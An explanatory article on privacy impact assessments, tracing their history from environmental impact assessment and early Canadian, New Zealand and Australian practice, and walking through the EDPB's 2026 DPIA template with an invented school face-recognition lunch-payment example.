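# Privacy impact assessment: what it is, how it works and how it became a model for assessing other technologies

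## What is a privacy impact assessment, and where did the idea come from?

A privacy impact assessment (PIA) is a process for working out how a project may affect people's privacy before it goes ahead, and for changing the project to reduce any harm. The project might be an identity card, an electronic road toll, a hospital database, a loyalty card or a new law. The organisation proposing the project normally carries out the assessment, with or without a hired consultant, and a privacy regulator may review the result. Officials and consultants in Canada, New Zealand and Australia developed the method into roughly its present form in the 1990s. It has since spread to companies and to Europe, where the law now requires one version of it for risky uses of personal data.

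### The definition, piece by piece

*Privacy impact assessment* (Clarke, 2009) defines a privacy impact assessment (PIA) as "a systematic process for evaluating the potential effects on privacy" of a project or proposed system. Roger Clarke, an Australian consultant who worked on some of the earliest assessments, has also supplied the standard history of PIAs. *The state of the art in privacy impact assessment* (Wright, 2012) gives a fuller definition, which came out of a comparison of methods in seven jurisdictions for the European Commission. It describes a PIA as a methodology for assessing the privacy impacts of a project, policy, service or product "and, in consultation with stakeholders, for taking remedial actions" to avoid or minimise the bad ones. Stakeholders are everyone with an interest in the project, including the people whose privacy it affects.

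A PIA is systematic, unlike a privacy concern that occurs to an engineer in a meeting. Blair Stewart, who worked in the New Zealand privacy commissioner's office, wrote one of the first papers on the subject, *Privacy impact assessments* (1996). According to Stewart, somebody has to identify the right questions, find competent people to answer them, open part of the work to the public and, at some stage, have an independent party review it. The assessors also need access to people with "stop-go" powers over the project.

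An organisation runs a PIA before or alongside development. Wright says an assessment is useless once the organisation has made all its decisions. The PIA should also continue after launch, because new risks can appear.

The risk assessments that companies already do cover risks to the company, such as a fine, bad publicity or a costly redesign. In a PIA, staff also consider how a system could affect people.

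Clarke, like Wright, expects a PIA to include consultation and remedial action. Neither is in Clarke's one-sentence definition, but both are among the eight features of a proper PIA that follow it. The assessors consider the interests of the people affected, "at least through representatives and advocates", and look for solutions as well as problems. Definitions differ more over how far the remedy has to go. Ghali (2020), in *Privacy impact assessments*, writing for Australian government agencies, describes an assessment that identifies the impact on individuals and recommends ways to manage, minimise or eliminate it. On that wording, an agency has finished once it has a list of recommendations, whereas Wright includes carrying them out as a step in the assessment itself.

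Clarke's eight features are best read as a standard, not as a description of what organisations do under the name. By his own account, most of what American federal agencies call PIAs, and many of those in the Canadian provinces, would not meet it, because staff there only check a system against a statute. He also requires "intellectual engagement" from senior managers, which is hard to verify from the outside and can easily be faked on a form.

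### Privacy and data protection

Personal data are information about an identifiable person, such as a tax record, a home address or a trail of phone locations. Data protection law governs what organisations may do with this information. Privacy is broader. Wright and Clarke both distinguish four kinds, which Tancock, Pearson and Charlesworth (2010) explain in *The Emergence of Privacy Impact Assessments*. Privacy of the person concerns the body, as with compulsory blood samples or biometric measurement. Privacy of behaviour concerns what people do, especially in sensitive matters such as sex, politics and religion, and it extends to systematic observation in public places. Privacy of communications concerns freedom from routine interception. Data protection law deals mainly with the fourth kind, privacy of personal data.

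Airport body scanners show that protecting data does not always protect privacy. After a man tried to blow up a flight to the United States on 25 December 2009, many countries began installing them, and Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission warned that the "naked" images risked breaching the right to privacy. Tancock and colleagues mention the worry that images could leak online, which is a data problem. But even if the machine deleted every image within a second, which would satisfy most rules about storage and disclosure, a stranger would still have looked at the passenger's body.

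The same gap underlies a dispute over names. Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a *data protection* impact assessment (DPIA) when processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Wright objected to the name while the regulation was still a leaked draft. He wrote that every other country used the term "privacy", and that organisations that saw only the words "data protection" could ignore other kinds of privacy. He has a point about subject matter, because a DPIA starts from the processing of data. But the leaked draft also referred to risks to "the rights and freedoms of data subjects" (the people the data are about), and those rights include freedom from discrimination and freedom of expression. A DPIA therefore applies to fewer kinds of project than a PIA but, at least on paper, covers more kinds of harm.

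### What a compliance check leaves out

Most data protection law descends from the "fair information practices", sets of principles that emerged from the late 1960s onwards and limit how organisations collect, store, use and disclose personal data. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, turned them into international guidelines in 1980. Clarke thinks the principles are "built on sand" because each organisation defines the purposes of its own systems, and all the other limits depend on those purposes. If an organisation states a broad enough purpose, it can justify collecting a great deal of data as necessary.

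Clarke is partisan here, since he was chairing an advocacy group when he wrote this, but his logic is sound. Checking a system against a rule such as "collect only what the purpose needs" doesn't show whether the purpose is a good one. That is why Stewart insists that a PIA deals with policy choices as well as legality, and above all with the question "ought we to do this?" He adds that when parliament sets up a new scheme by statute, the scheme is lawful by definition, so there is little for a compliance check to uncover.

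The advocacy group, the Australian Privacy Foundation, has published a comparison of the PIA with eleven neighbouring activities. (It tracks Clarke's eight features closely, so it does not count as independent support for them.) Three of the eleven are easy to mistake for a PIA:

| Activity | What staff examine | When | What they measure it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy impact assessment | One project | Before and during development | The law, and the needs, expectations and concerns of everyone affected |
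| Legal compliance check | One project or system | At any point | The relevant laws |
| Privacy audit | A system already in use | After launch | Existing laws, standards and internal rules |
| Privacy strategy | The whole organisation | Before any particular project | The organisation's own interests |

A PIA normally includes a compliance check. If that check replaces the full assessment, much can go unexamined, as a Canadian case from 2000 shows.

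Human Resources Development Canada, a federal department, kept a database called the Longitudinal Labour Force File for possible research. It drew on income tax records and many other sources. The file became widely known through the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Looking back, moving forward* (2000), the news release for that year's annual report. The commissioner, Bruce Phillips, said the file held as many as 2,000 pieces of information on each of more than 30 million people. Successive commissioners had assured Canadians that no single federal profile of them existed, and Phillips wrote that they had been wrong, "or not right enough for comfort".

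The government's defence was that nobody had broken the law. The prime minister told the House of Commons the next day that the departments had in general complied with it. On 29 May the minister responsible said the commissioner had found "that all laws had been abided" and had raised a concern about the future (both statements are recorded on openparliament.ca). Both were defending themselves, so their summaries of the commissioner's view deserve some caution. But Phillips did not accuse the department of any offence over the file in his release. He directed his legal complaint at Parliament, saying that the Privacy Act, which was almost twenty years old, in some ways set looser standards for government than a new bill set for business.

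Ontario's privacy commissioner had published a list of questions for a PIA in 1997, which *Privacy Impact Assessments* (Clarke, 1999) reprints in full. Several apply to the file, including whether the people in the database will know that it exists, whether anonymous or aggregate information could produce the same results, why the information needs linking with information from other databases, and how the public might react. An opposition member, quoting Phillips's report in the Commons, called the file a comprehensive, permanent and practically "invisible citizen profile", which implies that people did not know about it. Many thousands of people reacted by demanding to see what the file held about them, and less than two weeks after the report the minister told the Commons that the department was dismantling it.

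David Flaherty, a former privacy commissioner of British Columbia, wrote a few months later in *Privacy impact assessments* (2000) that a proper PIA might have prevented the affair. He had a financial interest in the claim, since by then he prepared PIAs for a living. After an assessment, the department might have kept a smaller or anonymous file, or told people about the file, instead of destroying it. A lawyer with only the statute to go by had no reason to raise any of these options.

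### Two ancestors

Clarke traces the PIA to two older practices, technology assessment and the environmental impact statement.

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's wider consequences, usually to inform legislators and the public. The US Congress had an office for it from 1972 to 1995, and several European parliaments have their own. Analysts estimate the probable harms of a technical change to society and the environment, and its possible benefits, using tools such as foresight studies, economic analysis and systems analysis. A PIA also tries to anticipate effects on people who did not commission the technology, but on a smaller scale. A technology assessment might examine nanotechnology in health care and produce advice for lawmakers, whereas a PIA might examine one hospital's new records system and, if the assessment is successful, lead to changes in that system.

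The environmental line began with the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which required federal agencies to produce an environmental impact statement for any plan that would significantly affect the environment. The statement had to describe the plan's good and bad effects and the alternatives to it. Many other countries later introduced requirements of some kind.

The law's weakness was that it required only a document, so an agency could comply and still build a damaging project. Tancock and colleagues describe agencies that hired consulting firms to write the statements, some of which took years to compile and ran to thousands of pages. Clarke adds that a statement could gloss over problems if nobody controlled or audited the work behind it. The press might also ignore the statement, and a government keen on development could then give very little weight to the damage and to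 public opinion. Developers complained of cost and delay and lobbied to weaken the rules, while people living near the projects grew cynical.

The answer was to make the work leading up to the document the thing that mattered. In an environmental impact assessment, which Tancock and colleagues date to the mid-1980s, the statement becomes one product among several. They set out the sequence:

1. identify the project;
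2. screen it, to see whether it needs an assessment;
3. scope the study, to decide what it should cover;
4. analyse the impacts;
5. look for mitigations;
6. write the statement;
7. have someone review it;
8. make the decision;
9. follow up afterwards.

The public takes part during the process, and assessors can return to an earlier stage because of what they learn at a later one. The process doesn't force a government to refuse a bad project, but it gives outsiders several chances to object before the decision, whereas a statement alone may give them none.

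Privacy advocates made the same change, somewhat later and faster. Their first term was "privacy impact *statement*". Flaherty says he can document it from the 1970s, but the earliest printed reference Clarke found is in Flaherty's 1989 book on surveillance, which describes a Canadian parliamentary committee that wanted agencies to submit such statements to the privacy commissioner. The cabinet rejected the proposal. By the mid-1990s, "assessment" had become the standard term. Clarke thinks the newer word emphasizes process, with published information, consultation and review, and he notes that it also gave a better acronym (PIA rather than PIS).

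The reasons for copying the process were practical. A project team can write a statement in an afternoon, after the design is fixed, but it needs longer to consult people, learn something and alter the design. Clarke made this complaint about the guidelines of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which referred to the "completion" of a PIA. He took that as a sign that officials saw a PIA as a form to fill in.

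In 1996 Stewart offered two definitions of a PIA and explained that both were definitions of environmental impact assessment in which he had replaced the word "environment" with "privacy". He also borrowed the division of labour. Someone who wants permission to alter the environment has to prepare the assessment, or pay for it, and make the case. Stewart argued that an agency that wants to intrude on privacy should do the same, because it will then "own the problem", and that the regulator should review the result. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Privacy impact assessments* records that, by the time the commission looked at the subject, the term had come to mean a formal assessment by the agency or its consultant, not one by the privacy commissioner. In Alberta, too, the people who designed the province's health PIAs had backgrounds in environmental management.

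There is less evidence that the PIA drew on technology assessment. Clarke calls technology assessment a primary intellectual thread and cites the congressional office's methods, but he quotes nobody who took a definition or a procedure from it. The two are similar and the timing fits, but it would be safer to call technology assessment part of the background to the PIA's development.

Ideas also passed from impact assessment to PIAs but not back. By 2009 the International Association for Impact Assessment, the field's professional body, had extended its guidance from environmental to social impacts, but Clarke found no articles on PIAs in 25 volumes of its journal.

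### The early record, 1970 to 2007

The idea of a privacy impact assessment is older than the name. Early European data protection laws, such as those of the German state of Hesse in 1970 and Sweden in 1973, commonly required organisations to register or obtain a licence before processing personal data, and somebody had to check the applications, mostly for compliance. Norway's 1978 law went further and had its inspectorate consider whether a proposed register might "cause problems for the individual person", which is close to assessing its impact.

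In the United States, a committee advising the Department of Health, Education and Welfare reported in 1973 on records, computers and the rights of citizens. It wanted those responsible for any new or expanded system of personal data to answer a set of questions explicitly. Tancock and colleagues list five:

- What purposes will the system and its data serve?
- How might the organisation achieve those purposes without collecting the data?
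- If officials will use the system to make decisions about individuals, does it hold only what those decisions require?
- Does the organisation need to keep identifiable data in a form that a computer can read, and how much?
- Do the expected uses justify the length of time for which the data will stay identifiable?

The second question is striking because an honest answer to it can end a project. But the committee's five questions amount to only about half of a PIA, because they are all about necessity. They don't cover what might happen to the people in the records, and answering them doesn't involve consulting those people.

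Four years later the national Privacy Protection Study Commission reviewed the US Privacy Act of 1974, which gave individuals a way to obtain and question their records. The commission found no mechanism anywhere for answering a prior question: "Should a particular record-keeping policy, practice, or system exist at all?" The Act required agencies to give notice of new systems, but the commission judged that section ineffective and wanted Congress and the executive to act. According to Clarke, one of its 160 recommendations built on this finding, but nobody took it up.

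The name may also date from 1973, two decades before it came into general use. Lance Hoffman, a computer security specialist, told Clarke in 2004 that he had helped prepare an ordinance for Berkeley, California, requiring a "privacy impact assessment", and that his 1973 textbook included the ordinance's text. But the claim rests on a private message. Tancock and colleagues repeat it from Clarke, and none of them say whether Berkeley ever carried out an assessment. The earliest use Clarke had a copy of is a January 1994 submission to the Ontario legislature, which recommended that institutions carry out a PIA before introducing any computer information system.

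An Australian law of 1990 came close to the PIA without using the term. It covered data matching, the comparison of records held by different agencies to find, for example, people claiming benefits they are not entitled to. Agencies had to write a "program protocol" that gave their justification for the matching, the alternatives they had considered, their reasons for rejecting them, and any cost-benefit analysis. Having to discuss alternatives and give reasons made the protocol more like an assessment than a declaration.

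Then, within about five years, several places started doing PIAs at roughly the same time. Which came first depends on what counts as a PIA. Clarke's list of early examples opens with his own work of April 1993 on a smart-card loyalty scheme for an Australian company. But elsewhere he calls that work a "strategy", and it is in his private files, so its claim to be first is weak. The earliest public examples on the list are Canadian. Ontario's privacy commissioner published one on intelligent transport systems in March 1995, and Flaherty, then commissioner in British Columbia, wrote one on provincial identity cards that September, with the term in its title.

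Ontario was also early to require PIAs. From June 1998, government IT projects needed a completed PIA before cabinet would approve them. The pressure for this came mainly from the Management Board Secretariat, a central agency that vetted government projects, rather than from the privacy commissioner. In British Columbia, PIAs became common in the public sector before any statute required them. Flaherty recalls a dispute in the spring of 1999 over whether a public registry of hospital waiting lists, which named the specialists concerned, needed a PIA. His staff thought it unnecessary, and the health ministry was reluctant. The ministry relented over a weekend and produced one within days. Flaherty's office approved it at once, and the registry was announced the next day. An assessment so close to launch is unlikely to have influenced the design much, but it did make the ministry explain what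 it was about to publish.

New Zealand contributed more to the theory. Stewart presented his paper at a forum in Christchurch in June 1996. During 1996 and 1997, amid public concern about a new driver licensing scheme, the privacy commissioner adopted a policy of encouraging PIAs in particular circumstances. An assessment of photo driver licences followed in November 1997, and a full handbook in 2002. The first known use of the term in Australia was by the telecommunications industry's ombudsman in 1995, but general federal guidelines were not final until 2006.

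Historians disagree about the United States' role in the origin of PIAs. The IRS issued PIA guidance in December 1996, years before New Zealand's handbook, and Tancock and colleagues cite this as evidence against the common assumption that New Zealand was the pioneer. Flaherty credits New Zealand and the Canadian provinces. Clarke knows about the IRS document but deliberately plays it down, arguing that American agencies made the term meaningless. He calls the country "a wasteland from the viewpoint of privacy policy". The IRS has a good claim to have issued the first official guidance under the name, but Clarke is probably right to look elsewhere for who developed the broad process described by his eight features.

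The method then spread through regulators. On the advice of its privacy commissioner, Hong Kong's immigration department had PIAs done at four phases of a new identity card between 2000 and 2004, though only the first seems to have been published. Canada's federal Treasury Board issued guidelines in 2002, after the labour force affair. Continental Europe had a narrower procedure called "prior checking", under which a 1995 directive required member states to identify risky processing and examine it before it began. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office commissioned a worldwide review in 2007 and published a handbook that December, the first PIA guidance in Europe. The early history of the PIA was largely written by people who were promoting it. Clarke worked on both the British review and the handbook, as did Charlesworth, who co-wrote the 2010 history.

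### Why it spread, and what it is for

Clarke gives two explanations for the spread of PIAs and does not choose between them. One is that the public reacted against governments and companies, which had become steadily more intrusive over the second half of the twentieth century. More and more people wanted to know what these organisations were doing and to have some control over it, and regulators and campaigners took up the PIA as a way to achieve this. On this explanation, an organisation that conducts a PIA is giving up some of its power over citizens or customers.

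The other explanation is ordinary good management. Many information systems work only if people adopt them and comply with their requirements. Some government and corporate schemes had low adoption, poor compliance and hostile press coverage, so managers began to treat privacy as a "strategic variable" and added it to the risks they already tracked. They used the term "PIA" because regulators and privacy lobbyists did.

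The evidence is consistent with both public controversy and risk management as causes. Several of the steps above followed public disputes over driver licences in New Zealand, the labour force file in Ottawa and, in British Columbia, the city of Victoria's decision to put property valuations on its website. But the bodies that gave PIAs force in Ontario and in the Canadian federal government were central agencies with an interest in preventing project failures, and in the guidelines of Ontario, Canada, Alberta, Australia and Britain, the PIA is part of risk management. The two causes are compatible because a scandal makes privacy a risk that managers have to deal with. The labour force affair, for example, reportedly cost its department millions of dollars.

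Views differ on the purpose of a PIA. If it exists to give the public some control, then consultation and publication are essential, and the assessment must be able to conclude that the project should not be built. Clarke quotes the political scientists Colin Bennett and Charles Raab, who would treat personal information systems as relatively dangerous "until shown to be (relatively) safe", which puts the burden of proof on the project's promoter. If a PIA exists to protect the organisation, it succeeds when the project goes ahead without trouble. Consultation is then useful to the extent that it warns of resistance, and publication is optional. The two views conflict over harms that nobody is likely to notice. Under the first, these are among the worst harms, because the people affected cannot object to them, while under the second they matter little, at least until a commissioner describes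 them in a news release.

The Australian Privacy Foundation deals with this by stating the purpose separately for the people affected and for the sponsor. The people affected want the project's effects understood and unnecessary harm avoided. The sponsor also wants to avoid harm, as well as costly rework. One assessment will often serve both. Flaherty, who had more practical experience than most, put the purposes in nearly the reverse of Clarke's order. He wrote in 2000 that the primary purpose is to let an organisation decide whether it complies with data protection law, and that meeting the public's moral and ethical expectations is an important secondary goal.

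Flaherty even thought that a PIA could justify relaxing a legal requirement if the cost of complying was disproportionate. His example was British Columbia's Workers' Compensation Board, which used social insurance numbers to keep track of workers whose hearing it tested over several years. Replacing the numbers would have cost half a million dollars. As commissioner, he agreed that this was too much for the benefit, and the Board kept using them. The decision may well have been sensible, though he does not mention anyone asking the workers.

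## How is an assessment carried out, step by step?

Published guides divide an assessment into four to eleven steps, but most of the work is the same. Since April 2026, European organisations have also had a common form for recording it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, based the form on existing national materials and earlier EU guidelines. Its members adopted the form, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), on 10 March, unanimously according to the EDPB's (2026) published minutes. The public could comment until 9 June.

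The EDPB's template does not seem to have a final version yet. According to *EDPB Publish Template DPIA*, a note by the Irish law firm Hayes Solicitors written after the comment period, the EDPB was still reviewing the submissions, and the template was not among the texts the EDPB announced after its plenary on 11 November. According to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), the national authorities have agreed to adopt the final version, either as their only form or as a "meta-template" that national forms must fit. The final version will probably keep the structure of version 1.0, though the details may change.

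The template is for recording the results of an assessment. Organisations don't have to use it, and those that do can still assess risk by whatever method they like. CEDPO (2026), a confederation of European associations of data protection officers, welcomed the template but told the EDPB that the value of any template depends less on its form than on the quality of the analysis behind it.

The French authority, the CNIL, also supplies the method. Its page *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)* offers a methodology guide, templates, case studies, a knowledge base for assessors and free software. The guide has four stages: context, fundamental principles (including necessity), risks and final validation. Assessors rate risks on four levels, from negligible to maximum. The CNIL can keep this method because the authorities agreed that national tools can use their own methods if their output fits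 the common template.

Wright recommends eleven steps, which match the EDPB template only in part:

| Stage | Where the EDPB template records it | Wright's steps |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold assessment | Part 0 (overview) | 1 |
| Team and scope | Part 0 | 2 |
| Description of the project and the data flows | Part 1 | 3 and 4 |
| Legal basis and existing safeguards | Part 2 | No separate step |
| Necessity and proportionality | Part 3 | No separate step |
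| Risks | Parts 3 and 4 | 4 and 6 |
| Mitigations | Part 4 | 6, 7 and 9 |
| Consultation | Part 5 | 5 |
| Decision | Part 6 | No separate step |
| Publication | Part 0, as a statement of intent | 8 |
| Review and updating | Parts 0 and 4 | 10 and 11 |

An invented example shows what happens at each stage. A school wants its 1,200 pupils to pay for lunch by looking at a camera on the till. A supplier would photograph each pupil once, and its software would turn the photograph into a face template, a string of numbers that describes the face. At lunch the software would compare the face at the till with the stored templates and charge the account of the closest match. The school's business manager has seen a demonstration and likes the system.

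### Threshold assessment, team and scope

A threshold assessment is a short first check of whether a full assessment is needed. In the EDPB template, it is a set of tick boxes under "reasons to conduct the DPIA". Some boxes cover situations in which EU law always requires a full assessment. Nine others cover warning signs from regulators' guidance, such as sensitive data, new technology, large scale and people who cannot easily refuse. The school ticks at least three of the nine, because it wants to use biometric data about children with a technology it has never used before. According to *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026), two are enough in most cases to require a full assessment.

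Britain's 2007 handbook had a more elaborate filter, which its designers describe in Warren, Bayley, Bennett and colleagues' *Privacy Impact Assessments: the UK experience* (2009). A project manager first answered eleven questions to see whether the project needed a full-scale PIA. One was whether the project might end people's ability to deal with an organisation anonymously. If all the answers were no, the manager answered fifteen more questions to see whether a small-scale PIA was worthwhile. Checks against particular laws came after these questions. The designers put the strategic questions first because a full PIA may change the project's design, so the manager needs to know early if one is required.

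Wright thinks the distinction between full-scale and small-scale assessments is artificial and would match the effort to the risk instead. He cites the privacy commissioner of the Australian state of Victoria, who warned that a project's size or budget is a poor guide to its effect on privacy. The school's camera, for example, might cost little and still affect privacy significantly.

Most guides recommend starting an assessment as early as possible. Wright found two exceptions, in Alberta and Ireland, where the guidance is to wait until the main features are settled in principle, because assessing a vague idea produces vague results. For the school, the right time is probably after the supplier has made a detailed proposal and before anyone signs a contract. Once the school has paid for the cameras, it will find it much harder to reject them.

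In Wright's scheme, the project manager starts the PIA, the organisation's privacy officer gives guidance, and a senior executive signs it off and is accountable for its quality. The team works from written terms of reference that specify the report's audience. Reports for the regulator and for parents might cover the same facts but would need different explanations. Some organisations hire consultants, who can be franker than staff about a bad idea and often know the law better. Warren and colleagues report complaints about "cookie cutter" assessments, in which a consultant reuses the same text for very different clients.

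The school puts the business manager, the network technician and the catering supervisor on the team. The school also has a data protection officer, an adviser who monitors how the organisation handles personal data. The head teacher will sign the assessment.

Next, the team sets the scope. The template has a box for what it has left out and why, which is more important than it looks. Suppose the supplier also wants to use the photographs to improve its software. If the school defines the project as "the tills", even a thorough assessment could miss the use that parents would mind most.

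### Describing the data and where they go

The team now lists every item of personal data, the purpose of each, and any secondary use. It then follows the data through five stages (collection, use, storage, sharing and deletion), ideally with a diagram. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) advises teams to include the equipment, software, people and premises involved, grouped sensibly, and to leave out trivial items. The description must also include any processor, a company that handles data on the controller's behalf. Here the school is the controller and the supplier is the processor.

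This work is dull, but it produces much of what an assessment finds. A brochure describes what a product does for its buyer, while following the data can uncover arrangements the buyer never asked about. The school's technician learns that the supplier would keep the face templates on its own servers, and that backups would remain for 90 days after a pupil left. The tills would also log the exact time of each purchase. The business manager had thought of this log as accounts, but it would also show which children were in the building at lunchtime each day.

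Part 2 of the template covers the law and the safeguards that the school already plans. For each kind of data, the team records why the project needs it, who receives it and how long the school will keep it. The team also records whether each safeguard is planned, partially implemented or implemented. The explainer reserves "implemented" for measures that staff have put into operation, with evidence that they work.

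The GDPR prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of data, including biometric data used to identify people, unless an exception applies. The school chooses explicit consent as its exception. The business manager overlooks that the school will then need another way for some children to buy lunch, because consent counts only if people can refuse without being penalised.

### Necessity and proportionality

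In a DPIA, processing is necessary only if it is effective, meaning it achieves its purpose to the required level, and is the least intrusive way of doing so. This test is stricter than everyday usage, in which "necessary" often means little more than "useful". The explainer calls for evidence on both conditions, such as the alternatives the organisation considered and how well each would work.

The team assesses proportionality only if the plan passes the necessity test. It weighs the benefits, to the people concerned and to everyone else, against the effects on their rights. A necessary plan can still be disproportionate. Even if face recognition were the only way to shorten a lunch queue, the school would have to consider whether a shorter queue justified collecting facial data from 1,200 children.

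How the organisation words its purpose strongly affects which technologies could achieve it. If the purpose is "quick and accurate payment for lunch", several could. If it is "payment without carrying anything", far fewer could, and the school has nearly decided the outcome by choosing that wording. Clarke's complaint that organisations define their own purposes applies here too. An assessor should therefore ask why the purpose matters, and to whom.

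The business manager writes that cards are "old-fashioned and often lost" and moves on to the risks.

### Harm when nothing goes wrong

Part 3 of the DPIA template has a table for risks that remain "even if everything works exactly as designed" and nobody breaks a rule. This table is easy to skip over, especially for people who come from computer security, who tend to look for hackers, lost laptops and careless staff. Those risks go in a later table, in part 4, under "non-default, accidental, unlawful, or abnormal events". There, teams should at least consider how someone could gain access to the data, how the data could change when they should not, and how they could disappear.

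The explainer attributes these risks to the purpose of the processing and to design choices such as unique identifiers or long storage periods. Better security does little to reduce them. Encryption protects a file from outsiders, but it does not limit what authorised readers can do with it. For example, the public objected to the Canadian labour force file, described earlier, because of what the department had deliberately built, not because anyone had broken into it.

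A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation*, a law firm's briefing, describes the separation of the two kinds of risk as a requirement of the template. In practice the boundary is less tidy, as three of the school's risks show:

- Theft of the face templates is plainly a departure from the design.
- Charging the wrong pupil looks like a malfunction, but any face recognition system has an error rate. If this one is right 99.5 per cent of the time and every pupil buys lunch, it will charge about six wrong accounts a day while working exactly to specification. That makes it a risk of the design.
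- Reuse of the till log for attendance checks could go in either table. If a teacher looks through the log against the rules, it is an abuse. If the governors approve the practice next year, it becomes a new purpose, and the school has to reassess the project.

Filling in both tables matters more than which one the team chooses for a borderline case. The team then scores the risks from both tables. It also has to weigh harms from the design against the benefits when it considers proportionality. Later sections cover how assessors find such harms and the catalogues they use.

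### Scoring the risks

For each risk, the team estimates the severity, meaning how badly it would affect people, and the likelihood. The template doesn't set a scale. According to the explainer, organisations often use between two and five levels and should state what each one means. The school uses four levels for each estimate. A severity of 1 is a nuisance that a phone call can put right, and 4 is harm that nobody can undo. A likelihood of 1 means hardly conceivable, and 4 means practically certain within a term. The school then multiplies the two numbers, which is the usual practice according to the explainer. It decides in advance that a product of 8 or more is high, 4 to 7 is medium and anything less is low.

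| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Product | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reuse the system for attendance checks | 3 | 3 | 9 | High |
| Someone steals the face templates | 4 | 2 | 8 | High |
| The till charges the wrong pupil | 1 | 4 | 4 | Medium |

The team gives theft the highest severity score because a child can change a stolen password but not their face. It scores reuse at 3 for likelihood because the log will already exist and schools have a strong reason to use it to find truants. Wrong charges are almost certain, but a refund corrects them.

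These are estimates of inherent risk. The EDPB uses this term for the risk with the safeguards that the organisation planned from the start, although it suggests a project with no protection at all. The supplier's encryption, for example, has already lowered the likelihood of theft to 2. An organisation that designs carefully will therefore report a lower inherent risk than a careless one with the same idea. A team could also exaggerate its improvement by leaving obvious safeguards out of the first plan and adding them later.

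Teams may adjust a score for "modulating factors". The explainer lists several that make a risk worse, including a very large number of people, sensitive data, and people in a position of dependence, such as children, patients or workers. Teams need to avoid counting a factor twice, as the school would if it gave theft a 4 partly because the victims would be children and then raised the score again for the same reason.

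### Why the product is a convention

The numbers in the table are ranks on what statisticians call an ordinal scale. Like finishing positions in a race, they show the order but not how far apart the ranks are. The school has decided that severity 4 is worse than severity 2, but it has not shown that 4 is twice as bad. Multiplying the scores treats it as if it were.

The choice of labels can change the result even when the school has learned nothing new about the canteen. Suppose the school decides that lasting harm deserves more weight and labels its top severity level 5 instead of 4. The levels are still in the same order, but theft now scores 10 and overtakes reuse, which stays at 9. If the school instead keeps the original severity labels and labels its top likelihood level 10, the wrong lunch bills come first with a score of 10, ahead of reuse at 9 and theft at 8.

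In each pair of these three risks, one is more severe and the other is more likely, so the ranks alone do not put any risk above another. Their order in the table comes from the decision to multiply the severity and likelihood ranks.

Multiplying likelihood by severity makes sense when both are real quantities. A 2 per cent yearly chance of losing €50,000 is an expected loss of €1,000 a year, which an insurer can compare with other expected losses. The school has no such figure for the chance of a theft, let alone for how much it would harm a child.

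The convention is still useful because it makes a team consider severity and likelihood separately and write both down, so that somebody else can disagree with a particular number. It is also reliable at the extremes, since a risk with the top rank on both scales comes first and one with the bottom rank on both comes last, whatever labels the school uses. It is less reliable for risks in between, where most of the arguments arise. The CNIL's method avoids some of this problem by plotting each risk on a grid of severity against likelihood, so that a reader can see whether a risk is severe but unlikely or minor but likely.

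The EDPB does not rely only on multiplying likelihood by severity either. A footnote in the template allows an organisation to treat a risk as unacceptable if the potential harm is very severe, even when its likelihood is low. Under strict multiplication, a low likelihood could always offset part of a high severity. With the footnote, the school could refuse to accept any chance of losing its pupils' face templates, whatever the calculated score.

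An organisation judges its own work, and no formula can correct for that. According to Rijo, FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low and still received a fine under the GDPR's article on DPIAs.

### Mitigation and rescoring

A mitigation is a change to the project that makes a harm less likely or less severe. In the template's table of additional measures, the team links each measure to the risks it addresses, discusses whether it will work and records whether it is in place. The team then scores the risks again, and the risk that remains is called the residual risk.

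The school makes three changes. It will keep the face templates on a machine in the school with no internet connection, and the supplier will not have a copy. It will delete purchase times every night, and the contract will forbid any use other than payment. Finally, the till will show the first name of the pupil it has recognised, and the pupil will press a button to confirm.

| Risk | Severity, before and after | Likelihood, before and after | Product, before and after | Level now |
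|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse for attendance checks | 3 → 3 | 3 → 2 | 9 → 6 | Medium |
| Theft of face templates | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 8 → 4 | Medium |
| Charging the wrong pupil | 1 → 1 | 4 → 2 | 4 → 2 | Low |

None of the measures lowers the severity, because the children would be harmed just as much if a thief did get the face templates. The team also has to consider whether each measure might create new risks. In an early version, the screen at the till displayed the pupil's account details. This would have shown everyone in the queue who was getting free meals, so the screen now shows only a first name.

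The new scores are predictions, because all three measures are still only planned and the likelihood of reuse depends on future governors keeping the rule. The template therefore has a section for a practical plan, with the people responsible, the deadlines and how the organisation will check that the measures work. Wright asks for the same plan, plus an explanation for any recommendation that the organisation decides not to carry out.

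Theft now scores 4, the same as wrong lunch bills did at the start. The school's scoring method therefore treats a small chance of permanently losing control of 1,200 children's biometric data as equal to regular small refunds. Still, no risk is in the high band any more, and the business manager is ready to ask for approval.

### Consultation

Part 5 of the template has two boxes. In the first, the team records the data protection officer's advice and what the organisation did about it. In the second, it records the views of the people affected, or their representatives, "where appropriate". An organisation that did not ask them has to explain why.

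Consultation comes late in the form, after the scoring. Wright puts it before the identification of risks and solutions, because the people affected often know about effects that the assessor would not have considered, and can have their own views on how severe a risk is. He argues that an organisation that consults only "safe" stakeholders makes a sham of the process and loses this information. A team using the template can still consult early, since the EDPB advises reading the whole form before starting and does not impose a method. But a team that completes the form in order will consult people only after it has scored the risks.

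The school does this late. It holds a meeting for parents, and some say they will refuse consent. Several older pupils ask what is wrong with a card. The most useful comment comes from the kitchen staff, who say the queue is slow because children take a long time to choose their food, while paying takes hardly any time.

The data protection officer then goes back to the sentence in part 3 about cards being old-fashioned. The purpose was quick and accurate payment. With four tills and an hour for lunch, each till has to serve 300 pupils, or one every twelve seconds, and tapping a card takes less time than that. If somebody steals a card, the school can cancel the account number on it. If a child forgets the card, the cashier can look up the name. The school will need a system like this anyway for families that refuse consent.

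So the plan probably fails the necessity test, even though its scores improved. The residual scores only compare the plan with an earlier version, but to judge necessity the school has to compare it with other plans. Even if every residual score had fallen to 1, a card would still serve the same purpose without collecting children's facial data.

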